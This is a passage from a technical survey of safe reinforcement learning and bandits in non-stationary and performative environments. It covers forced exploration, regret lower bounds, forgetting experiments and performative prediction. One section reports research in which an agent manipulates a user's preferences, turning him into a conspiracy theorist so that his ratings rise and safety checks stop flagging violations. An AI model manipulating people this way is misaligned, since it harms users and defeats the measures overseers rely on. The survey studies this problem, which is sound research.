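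To learn both values, the controller needs persistent excitation, meaning that its inputs vary enough in every stretch of some fixed length to determine all the unknowns. In the example, the sum of the matrices φₜφₜᵀ over each stretch, where φₜ = (yₜ, uₜ), must exceed a fixed positive multiple of the identity matrix. A settled controller fails this condition because all its φₜ point in the same direction.

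The control theorist Brian Anderson analysed the consequence, known as bursting, in 1985. A controller that has to follow change gives old data less weight, so its estimates wander when the new data contain little but noise. Suppose the true values are a = 1.2 and b = 1, but the estimate of b wanders to 0.5. If the controller tries to cancel each deviation, it sets k = 1.2/0.5 = 2.4. Each deviation is then −1.2 times the one before, and after 25 steps the swings are almost a hundred times as large. Swings this large make a and b easy to estimate, so the controller recovers, and the system stays quiet until the next burst.

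A burst is in effect a re-test whose timing and size nobody chose. Small, deliberate variations in the input are safer, as long as they stay within the certified range.

### Forcing tests on neglected actions

The same problem arises in bandits, where an agent repeatedly chooses among several actions and sees only the reward of the one it chose. A good bandit algorithm soon uses the best action almost all the time. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, points out that a neglected action can then become the best one without changing the rewards the agent sees. To detect such changes, the agent must therefore try actions that may earn less, even when its observations contain no noise.

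One of Zhang's algorithms, designed for exact readings, divides the run into intervals of H steps, tries every action once at the start of each interval, and then uses the best one until the interval ends. Short intervals waste steps on inferior actions, while long ones leave the agent relying on old readings. With ten actions, 10,000 steps and a variation budget of 1, the best H is about 224, and regret is guaranteed to be at most about 900.

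If the budget is small, the agent can safely skip some tests. After one reading of each action, it permanently drops any action that trails the best by more than twice the budget, since that action can never catch up. Similarly, an action certified safe with a margin of 0.5 needs no re-testing if the safety measure can change by at most 0.3 over the rest of the run. Zhang warns against using such a filter without a valid bound on the change.

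Zhang also calculates how much an agent can lose by testing less when one neglected action may become the best at an unknown step. With nine neglected actions, a gap of 0.5 in reward and 10,000 steps, and ignoring constant factors, an agent that accepts no regret in a stable world can lose 5,000 after a change. Accepting a regret of 50 in the stable world reduces that possible loss to about 560, and accepting 150 reduces it to about 300, so a modest amount of testing prevents most of the loss.

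Many algorithms that detect changes therefore schedule forced tests of actions they would otherwise ignore. DAL, the method in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, tries each action in a chosen set once, runs an ordinary bandit algorithm for a while, and repeats. With five actions and a testing frequency of 0.05, it makes five forced tests in every 100 steps, one of each action. At that rate, the 14 readings needed to detect a drop of one standard deviation in an action take about 1,400 steps, so a certificate that lasts nine steps will expire long before the drop is detected.

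DAL reduces the number of tests by choosing actions that also inform the agent about other actions. If rewards depend linearly on ten features, testing ten suitable actions is enough, even if the agent has a million to choose from. If the agent shows ten items at a time out of 100 and sees the result for each item, ten tests cover all 100.

Smoothness alone helps much less. Suppose each controller value ranges from 0 to 1, the rewards of two settings differ by at most 2 per unit of distance between them, and every change alters the reward of some setting by at least 0.4. The formula for DAL's test grid then gives 11 settings for one controller value, 121 for two and 14,641 for four. Holzapfel and colleagues tuned four values on their quadcopter, so a single round of tests would take 14,641 flights. DAL can also learn which actions are most worth testing, and in experiments this detected changes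 sooner than testing them in strict rotation.

Forced tests don't always reduce regret. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2024) compared an algorithm by Besson and colleagues, which forces tests, with two similar algorithms that do not. On problems where each change affected a random selection of five actions, the algorithms without forced tests had lower regret, probably because many changes affected the action in use.

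The experiments also included a harder problem, in which only the worst action changes and becomes slightly better than the rest. In runs with ten changes, the algorithm with forced tests reported an average of 8.3 changes on the first kind of problem but only 1.2 on the harder one. The changes were also smaller in the harder problem, so neglect of the worst action does not explain the whole difference.

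### When the forced test may be the accident

A forced test can cause an accident if the action has become dangerous. *DARLING*, which extends forced testing to problems where actions have after-effects, sets aside whole episodes in which the agent picks every action at random. If an episode has ten steps and one of five actions is dangerous in every state, 89% of these episodes include the dangerous action at least once. The method's analysis also assumes that the agent can reach the states where changes may occur, but a cautious agent deliberately avoids some of them.

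A pessimistic agent can force tests only on actions that still have a certificate. Such a test is as safe as any other use of the action, provided the drift bound is correct. Once the certificate lapses, the agent must not test the action directly and has to rely on a certified neighbour to renew the certificate. Forced tests can therefore maintain a safe set, but they cannot safely restore an action that has lost its certificate and has no certified neighbour.

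### A limit that no algorithm can beat

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, prove that no algorithm can track a changing bandit perfectly. For A actions, T steps and a variation budget V between 1/A and T/A, every algorithm has a worst-case regret of at least

C·(A·V)^(1/3)·T^(2/3)

where C is a fixed constant. In the proof, the run consists of equal batches. One randomly chosen action in each batch pays slightly more than the others, by an amount ε, and a new draw at the start of the next batch makes everything learned so far useless.

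An agent needs roughly 1/ε² readings to tell apart two actions that differ by ε. If ε is 0.1, a batch of about 100 steps is too short to identify the better action reliably, so the agent loses about 0.1 on average on many of the steps. Each new batch uses about 0.1 of the variation budget, so a run of 10,000 steps, or about 100 batches, needs a budget of about 10.

This limit grows with the budget and the length of the run at the same rates as Ding and Lavaei's regret bound, so the slow improvement they found is not a weakness of their algorithm. The limit also doubles if the agent has eight times as many actions.

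The theorem is about reward and does not limit violations, but it applies to cautious agents.

Algorithms can come close to this limit. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (Wei and Srivastava, 2021) shows that periodic resets, a sliding window of recent data and gradual discounting of old data all achieve the best possible order of regret. But the reset period, window length or discount rate must suit the speed of change, which the designer may not know.

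### Whether the agent can do without knowing the rate of change

Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, claim the best possible order of regret for most of the problems they consider, without knowing in advance how much the environment changes. Their method, MASTER, runs many copies of an ordinary learning algorithm over randomly scheduled stretches of different lengths. At each step, the active copy with the shortest stretch chooses the action. Short copies are meant to catch large changes quickly, and long ones to catch small changes. MASTER restarts if either of two tests shows that the rewards differ too much from the copies' estimates.

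Gerogiannis and colleagues showed that MASTER's tests for change are far too strict to be useful. In a run of 100,000 steps, even the easier test cannot trigger, because it requires a quantity that never exceeds 1 to reach a threshold of at least 11.5. They calculate that the tests can trigger only in runs of at least 1.24 billion steps. By their own formulas, however, that figure applies to the stricter test, and the easier one could trigger in runs of at least about 80 million steps. In 4,000 simulated runs of 100,000 steps for each kind of problem, MASTER never reported a change, and it performed much like an algorithm that restarts at random.

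The regret bound has a similar problem. For runs of up to 4 × 10¹⁴ steps, it exceeds the regret of an agent that earns nothing.

This criticism left open whether MASTER works in theory, but *DARLING* also reports an error in the proof. Wei and Luo assume that a certain event has occurred, then calculate how often each copy runs without accounting for how that assumption changes the probabilities. According to *DARLING*, the error invalidates the regret bound and has no known fix.

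All the critical papers come from one research group, which also proposes rival methods, so an independent check of the claimed error would be valuable. The argument about thresholds can be verified with a few lines of arithmetic, and that argument alone is enough to show that MASTER as published is impractical.

The rival methods test the readings directly for change, and they did better in the group's experiments. DAL, for instance, doesn't require the number or size of the changes as input, but its guarantee holds only if every change is large enough to detect and comes long enough after the previous one. The designer doesn't have to specify a rate of change but still has to make assumptions about it. The same would apply to an agent that set its own re-testing schedule. It might do well in practice, but its certificates would depend on the assumption that no change is too small or too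 sudden for its tests.

### When the new safe region is out of reach

Even an agent that tests quickly may be unable to reach a safe action. In a fixed world, SafeOpt cannot cross a band of dangerous settings to reach safe ones on the other side. Prajapat and colleagues note the same limit for whole policies, and their theorem covers only policies connected to those already certified. In a changing world, a region that was connected at first can also split.

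Suppose a controller setting ranges from 0 to 10 and every value is safe, but the safety measure at 5 is only 0.1. If that measure falls by 0.05 per step, the middle of the range is unsafe after three steps. An agent that has recently tested only low settings keeps its certificates for those but soon loses them for the high settings, even though the high settings may remain safe for years.

The agent cannot certify settings on the far side of the gap by their similarity to low settings. If a low setting had enough margin to certify a point on the far side, it would also certify everything in between, including the unsafe middle. The drift in this example never exceeds its bound, so slow drift does not protect the agent.

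An agent that anticipates the split can keep both sides certified by testing on each. The TVSafeOpt rule allows this because either side can support its own certificates. But if the agent can keep nine certificates in total, it has only four or five on each side. A mobile robot has a harder choice because it cannot be on both sides of a gap at once.

An abrupt change can move the whole safe region. Suppose a robot arm is safe with settings from 2 to 5 when it carries a light load and from 6 to 8 when it carries a heavy one. If the load suddenly changes, all the old settings become unsafe, and no sequence of safe tests leads to the new safe settings. The agent then has to be given a new starting point, for example by the backup controller in the event-triggered method or by a mentor. Designers could also provide several safe settings in advance, one for each condition they foresee.

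The optimality theorem of Li and colleagues does not count this loss, because it considers only settings that the agent can safely reach.

### Whether to keep old data

DAL, DARLING and the event-triggered method discard old data after an alarm. Besbes and colleagues describe the choice of how much to keep as a tension between remembering and forgetting. Using more old readings averages out more noise, but the environment may have changed since they were taken.

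Discarding old data is wasteful when conditions return. A heating system goes through winter every year, and a rover may drive back to terrain it has crossed. If learning a condition safely takes 500 steps and conditions alternate every 1,000, an agent that discards its data at every change spends half its time relearning.

The agent could instead store its readings labeled by condition and retrieve them when the condition returns, but it would need evidence that the condition is the same. Even if a few cautious tests match last winter's readings, a worn part might have made some untested setting dangerous, and the agent would then restore a stale certificate. It is safer to use the stored readings to decide which settings to test first, and to require new readings before certifying any setting.

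Neural networks make this harder because training under new conditions changes the same weights that hold what the network learned under earlier ones. Researchers call the resulting loss of earlier skills catastrophic forgetting.

### Three robots that had to remember

Coursey and colleagues measured both this loss and safety on three simulated robots. They told the agent about every change in conditions, and the safety constraints were soft, so violations counted against the agent but did not end the episode.

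- The running robot from the earlier example had to stay below 3.2 metres per second. It went through eight stretches of a million steps each, sometimes intact and sometimes without its front or back leg.
- A four-legged robot had to stay below 2.6 metres per second on the same schedule, and lost both front or both back legs at a time.
- A robot arm had to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug that stood in the way. The task changed every two million steps, and the sequence ran twice.

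They compared eight methods. PPO is a standard learning algorithm that ignores safety. CPO, PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID add a limit on cost, the last two through an adjustable price like the one in Ding and Lavaei's algorithm. Experience replay mixes stored data from earlier conditions into the training. PPO+EWC uses elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to weights that mattered before. Its penalty is

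(λ/2)·Σᵢ Fᵢ·(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ is a weight now, θᵢ* is its value at the end of an earlier task, Fᵢ estimates its importance to that task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The two remaining methods, Safe EWC and CF-EWC, are new. Safe EWC also subtracts five times the safety cost from the reward. CF-EWC gives less importance to weights associated with behaviour that incurred safety costs, so the network can change them more freely.

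Forgetting is the drop in reward between the end of one visit to a condition and the start of the next, as a share of the range of rewards. For the arm, it is based on the success rate. Cost is the total per visit. These are the averages over five runs for the two running robots:

| | Reward, one leg lost | Forgetting | Cost | Reward, two legs lost | Forgetting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
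| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 | 3,282 | 0.022 | 9,181 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 | 2,709 | 0.303 | 886 |
| PPO-Lag | 1,554 | 0.284 | 831 | 2,676 | 0.001 | 1,010 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 | 2,689 | 0.013 | 801 |
| PPO+EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 | 3,645 | 0.008 | 11,062 |
| Experience replay | 505 | 0.173 | 667 | – | – | – |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 | 2,690 | 0.051 | 312 |
| CF-EWC | 2,067 | 0.221 | 6,294 | 3,740 | 0.006 | 11,209 |

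Experience replay ran out of memory on the four-legged robot and the arm. The results for the arm were:

| | Success rate | Forgetting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 89% | 0.440 | 112,210 |
| CPO | 85% | 0.560 | 68,818 |
| PPO-Lag | 12% | 0.025 | 55,758 |
| CPPO-PID | 1% | −0.618 | 18,057 |
| PPO+EWC | 88% | 0.366 | 130,253 |
| Safe EWC | 14% | 0.070 | 25,014 |
| CF-EWC | 79% | 0.510 | 126,259 |

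Coursey and colleagues conclude that staying safe and remembering are fundamentally in tension, and that existing methods generally fail to do both. The results for the arm support the second conclusion. Every method with a success rate above 15% had a high cost and forgot a good deal. The methods with low costs hardly ever completed the task, so any low forgetting among them means little, because they had learned almost nothing.

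The evidence for a tension is weaker on the running robots. CPO forgot much more than plain PPO on both, but CPPO-PID forgot no more than PPO on the first robot, and on the second it forgot less while cutting the cost by 91%. PPO+EWC is designed to prevent forgetting, but on the first robot it forgot exactly as much as PPO. Safe EWC had the lowest cost on both robots, but on the first its standard deviation was 452, so its lead over CPO there could be due to chance.

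A speed limit is also an easy constraint to satisfy, since a robot that runs badly rarely exceeds it. This probably explains why experience replay, which earned the least reward, had few violations.

Coursey and colleagues also tried moving the safety penalty in Safe EWC from the reward to the training loss. The cost rose from 393 to 6,423, and they suggest that the penalty was too weak. But the reward, forgetting and cost all match those of PPO+EWC to the last digit, which suggests that the penalty had no effect. A recorded cost is a fixed number during an update, so adding it to the loss doesn't change how training updates the weights.

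The finding most relevant to stale certificates is that violations often rose just after a change. On the first running robot, they rose at the start of each new stretch under every method for which Coursey and colleagues plotted violations, although the speed limit stayed the same. Under CPO, violations rose sharply both times the arm's task switched from the tap to the button. Safe EWC avoided these peaks, perhaps partly because it rarely completed the task.

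The methods based on elastic weight consolidation saved their weights when a change was announced. None of the eight methods used the announcement to slow down or switch to a backup controller while waiting for new data to show that their behaviour was still safe.

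## What happens when users or adversaries change in response to the agent

Coursey and colleagues changed the conditions on a fixed schedule, regardless of what their robots did. When people share the environment, the agent's own choices can trigger changes.

Suppose a navigation service may send drivers down a residential street only while the street carries fewer than 50 cars a minute. For a year the service recommends other routes, and the street carries about 20 cars a minute, a figure that never changes by more than one from day to day. With a drift bound of 1, the street's certificate should last about 30 days. The service then recommends the street, and an hour later it carries 80 cars a minute. The drift bound and any trend fitted to the year's data were correct while the service kept its old policy, but they gave no information about a new one. Tomashevskiy's survey calls this active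 change.

### Retraining on data that the agent has altered

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied systems whose predictions affect what they predict. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on the latest data. If D(θ) is the distribution of data that arises while a model with parameters θ is in use, then

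θₜ₊₁ = the parameters with the lowest average loss on data from D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it gives rise to returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable model if

ε·b/g < 1

The number ε measures how strongly people respond. Moving the parameters by one unit shifts the data by at most ε in Wasserstein distance. The loss function's slope changes by at most b per unit of change in the parameters or the data, and its curvature is at least g. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most ε·b/g.

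In their simulation of credit scoring, ε depends on how easily applicants can change what the bank sees. If changing a feature by z costs an applicant z²/(2ε), the best response to a linear score with weight θ is a change of size εθ. Performative prediction does not usually model these incentives, and *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) notes that it assumes a smooth response instead.

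A delivery robot on a pavement illustrates what the condition means for safety. People leave room for a fast robot and crowd a slow one. When the robot travels at 1 metre per second, the highest safe speed is 0.9, and each reduction in the robot's speed lowers the safe speed by ε times that reduction. Every night the robot estimates the safe speed from that day's data and adopts it for the next day. With squared error as the loss, b equals g, so the condition becomes ε < 1.

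| Day | Speed, ε = 0.5 | Amount above safe speed | Speed, ε = 1.2 | Amount above safe speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.100 | 1.000 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 0.050 | 0.900 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.850 | 0.025 | 0.780 | 0.144 |
| 4 | 0.825 | 0.013 | 0.636 | 0.173 |
| 5 | 0.813 | 0.006 | 0.463 | 0.207 |
| 6 | 0.806 | 0.003 | 0.256 | 0.249 |

With ε = 0.5, the violations shrink as the robot approaches a stable speed of 0.8. With ε = 1.2, they grow, and by the seventh day the robot has almost stopped. In both cases it drives too fast every day, because each night's certificate describes people who were responding to the previous speed.

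A robot that knew ε could do better. With ε = 0.5, it could calculate on the first night that 0.8 would still be safe after people had adjusted, and switch to it immediately. With ε = 1.2, it would find that no lower speed is safe, so it would need a remedy other than slowing down.

### Responses that jump

The theorem assumes that a small change in the model causes a small change in behaviour. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, point out that this assumption fails whenever people act on a threshold. For example, schools often give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and data from Wisconsin show a jump in actual graduation rates at the cutoff.

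Perdomo and colleagues give an extreme example. A model predicts a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least 1/2, and 1 if it is lower. Retraining on the latest data then makes the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable model exists. Even when a stable model does exist, it may be too hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that once ε·b/g is slightly above 1, finding one can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem with no known efficient algorithm.

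Farina and Perdomo avoid both obstacles by randomizing. They run any learning algorithm with sublinear regret for T rounds, then pick one of its T models at random for each prediction. However people respond, no single model would do better on the resulting data than this random choice by more than the regret divided by T, on average. In the example, an algorithm that averages all past outcomes, instead of using only the latest, soon makes predictions close to 1/2, and a random choice among those predictions is nearly stable.

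The result applies broadly because its guarantee is weak. A prediction of 1/2 always has a squared error of 1/4, and the mixture counts as stable only because no other fixed prediction does better on the same data. The mixture also reuses early models, including any that the agent has since found unsafe. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) partly addresses this problem. A single stable model can replace the mixture if the response is weak and smooth enough for the older theorem to apply.

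A stable model can still be unsafe. Perdomo and colleagues show that when people respond only weakly, a stable model is close to the model with the lowest loss after everyone has responded. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that with a stronger response, the stable model can be the worst one available. For example, let the loss be θ²/2 − zθ, where z is how people behave, and let them respond with z = 0.8θ. Each retraining multiplies θ by 0.8, so θ goes to 0. But the loss after people respond is −0.3θ², which is highest at 0.

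### Policies that reshape their environment

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends the theory to agents whose actions affect what happens later. Each policy π produces its own Markov decision process, with transition probabilities P_π and rewards r_π. A policy is stable if it is optimal in the process it produces.

Their convergence theorem needs a smooth response and a penalty that keeps the agent from concentrating on a few states and actions. The penalty is λ/2 times the sum of the squares of d(s, a), the discounted number of times the agent expects to take action a in state s. With S states, discount factor γ, and sensitivities ε_r for rewards and ε_p for transitions, retraining converges if

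λ > 12·S^(3/2)·(2ε_r + 5S·ε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴

With ten states, a discount factor of 0.9 and both sensitivities at 0.01, λ must be about 2 million. If no reward exceeds 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10, so with a penalty of that size, reward would have almost no effect on the agent's choices.

Their experiment needed far less. One agent steered a figure across a grid with costly cells, and simulated followers could overrule its moves. A parameter controlled how sharply the followers favoured the better option. At a value of 10, they were 2.7 times as likely to choose an option better by 0.1 as the alternative, and at 200, almost 500 million times as likely. The followers in effect switched all at once at 200, and retraining with λ = 1 failed to converge. With the parameter at 10, retraining converged only if λ was large enough.

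In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) studies how much an agent can achieve without assuming a smooth response, since opponents who always choose their best reply may switch abruptly. The result depends on the type of stability. Local stability measures possible improvements according to how often the current policies visit each state. A learning algorithm can reach it under any response, with a shortfall that shrinks as 1/√T, even when several agents learn at once. Global stability requires a comparison with every alternative policy, including those that would mostly visit states the agent now rarely visits. Mandal gives an example in which local stability is perfect but every mixture of policies falls well short of global stability.

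An agent can therefore be in equilibrium with the people it meets and still be wrong about a part of the environment it avoids. To bound this error, Mandal assumes a cap ε_P on how much the transition probabilities can vary across policies. The upper bound on the agent's shortfall then settles at order γε_P/(1 − γ)³. With ε_P = 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.9, that is about 9, ignoring constants, when no policy can earn more than 10. The corresponding lower bound is about 0.09, so the unavoidable shortfall could be much smaller than the upper bound.

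People also take time to respond. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) models this delay by letting each new environment depend on both the previous one and the policy in use. If people complete a fifth of their adjustment each day, a re-test on the first day reveals only a fifth of the eventual change, so the agent may certify a policy before people have fully reacted to it.

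### When the agent can change what counts as harm

In the cases so far, people's behaviour changes but the safety limit keeps its meaning. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers agents that can change what people want, and so the standard by which people judge the agents.

In one of their examples, an agent can either show a user called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob does not want to see them and rates the first one −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one 100. The sum of the ratings he gives at each step is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. An agent that maximizes this sum and plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him.

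If Bob's current ratings also serve as the safety measure, the policy breaks the limit once and then passes every test, even though every step is a violation by his original standard. No change detector that looks for bad readings would raise an alarm, because the readings improve.

Fixing the standard at the start doesn't solve the problem. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the agent learns his preferences, the agent will try to keep him one, even if he later changes his mind. Following the original standard can also change the user so that he no longer holds it. In another example, Derek wants to be a poet, so the agent encourages him, but living as a poet makes him dislike it, and he rates every further step at −10.

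Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible standards for judging an agent that can influence its user, including the user's view at each moment, at the end, and as it would have developed without the agent. Each standard either rewards some undesirable influence or makes the agent too cautious to be useful. More data would not show which standard to choose, because undesirable influence can produce the same data as influence that most people would welcome, such as good teaching.

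Unambiguous desirability is the criterion closest to a pessimistic agent's reasoning. A policy passes if it does at least as well as doing nothing under every standard the user could come to hold. If the designer has listed all the possible standards, this certificate cannot go stale when the user's standards change. In Bob's case, however, only inaction passes. An agent held to this criterion may have no useful actions left, as can happen with an agent whose drift bound is too high.

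### An opponent who sets the limits

Users may respond in ways that cause problems for the agent, but they are not usually trying to make it fail. Theorists also study the worst case, in which an opponent chooses the rewards and the safety limits after seeing what the agent has done. In *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009) compare the agent's reward with the highest it could have earned within the limits had it known the opponent's choices in advance. They prove that no agent can always match this benchmark while keeping its average violation at zero in the long run.

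An example with two actions shows why. A run lasts 1,000 steps, and at each step the agent takes either a bold or a careful action. The careful action earns nothing and never breaks the limit. For the first 500 steps, the bold action earns 1 and breaks the limit by 1. The opponent then decides what the bold action does for the last 500 steps. If the opponent is generous, the bold action creates 1 unit of slack each time but earns nothing. If the opponent is harsh, the bold action has no effect.

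Against the generous opponent, an agent that is always bold earns 500 with a total violation of 0. Against the harsh one, the agent can't offset any violation, so the best it can do is stay careful throughout and earn 0. During the first 500 steps, the agent cannot know which opponent it faces. If it is bold half the time, it ends up 250 short of the benchmark against the generous opponent or 250 over the limit against the harsh one. Being bold more or less often makes one of these results worse. Both figures double in a run twice as long, so regret and violation cannot both be sublinear.

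Whether a violation now is acceptable depends on slack that the opponent may not provide later, so better information about the present would not help the agent. *Lazy Lagrangians with Predictions for Online Learning* (2022) proves a similar result for an agent that sees each step's rewards and constraints before it acts.

Mannor and colleagues also show how much reward an agent can guarantee. For each way of dividing the opponent's moves into groups, the total is the sum of the best rewards that meet the limit within each group separately. The agent can guarantee the lowest of these totals, and with a single constraint no strategy can guarantee more. In the example, the first 500 steps form a group in which only the careful action is acceptable, so the guarantee is 0. To meet the limit over the long run, the agent must give up the reward that depended on future slack.

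*Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) similarly changes the benchmark. It compares the agent only with strategies that stay within budget over every window of K steps. Always being bold exceeds the budget in the first half, so that strategy is excluded and the careful agent no longer has any regret.

An opponent has much less power if the agent has no benchmark to match and only has to keep its average loss within a limit. *Approachability in unknown games* (2014) gives a strategy that succeeds against any opponent, as long as the agent has a reply that meets the limit for every mix of the opponent's moves. Suppose an opponent places an obstacle on the left or the right, and the agent may hit it at most half the time. An agent that always picks the same side can exceed the limit, but one that picks by tossing a coin stays within it on average.

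### Opponents with limited power

The impossibility result requires an opponent who can change a large part of the run. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* gives a √T + C bound on positive violation, which is useful only if the total change C is small. In the bold-or-careful example, C is roughly 500, so the bound allows the loss of 250 and does not contradict the impossibility result.

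If the constraints and rewards are drawn at random with the same probabilities at every step, C is 0 and only the √T term of the bound remains. The first 500 steps are then a fair sample of the last 500, and the generous and harsh continuations no longer begin identically. If the environment is mostly random with occasional interference, the bound worsens in proportion to the interference.

An opponent also has less power if the limit depends on an average of all its past moves. After 1,000 steps, one more move on a scale from 0 to 1 changes that average by at most about 0.001. *Online Learning under Adversarial Nonlinear Constraints* (2023) uses such an average to study an opponent who plays its best reply 80% of the time and a random move otherwise. The permitted region still moves slowly, so the agent has a drift bound that the opponent cannot break. But averaging only helps if harm depends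 on the average, which it does not in a collision.

### Which assumption fails first

If an agent's certificates weaken at a known rate, the first assumption to fail is that the drift bound L applies to the agent's next policy. A designer could add a response bound κ, the most that a safety measure can change per unit of change in the policy. With a lower bound of 0.4 and κ = 2, the agent may change its policy by at most 0.2, less an allowance for ordinary drift. It then waits for people to adjust and tests again before taking the next step. The navigation service could start by sending 5% of its drivers down the street. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a milder version, in which a penalty prevents large jumps between successive models.

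κ is easier to estimate than L in one respect, because an engineer can't sample next month's conditions today but can change a policy slightly and see how people respond. This works only if the response is smooth. If drivers switch routes only when a street becomes two minutes faster, small trials below that threshold will produce an estimate of κ near zero.

An agent that waits for evidence of change relies on old data to judge a new policy. SPIN, the method of Chandak and colleagues, assumes that the environment changes independently of the agent's actions. This is the first assumption to fail when users respond to the agent, because users in all the past episodes were responding to earlier policies. ETSO's trigger can still detect users' response to the new policy once it occurs, but the agent must stay safe until then, and its backup controller must stay safe after people respond to that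 controller.

When the designer caps total violations, the variation budget is the first assumption to fail. An opponent can change the environment at every step, so the budget grows with the length of the run and the bounds are no longer sublinear. Ordinary users can use up the budget too. If they respond to each restart of Ding and Lavaei's method, the restarts meant to handle change will cause more of it.

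Adaptive conformal inference is more robust to such changes. Gibbs and Candès's bound on its error rate holds even if an opponent chooses the outcomes in response to the agent, but the opponent can make the few permitted errors the harmful ones.

The agent's models in Cohen and Hutter and in Appel and Kosoy can include people who respond to the agent, but neither guarantee covers responses outside those models. The earlier assumption that people will treat the agent as they treated its mentor can also fail. For example, a human driver may show a car that it is safe to edge slowly into a crossing because pedestrians step back. If pedestrians learn that the car always brakes for them and stop stepping back, the driver's example no longer shows that edging forward is safe, even though the car copies it exactly.
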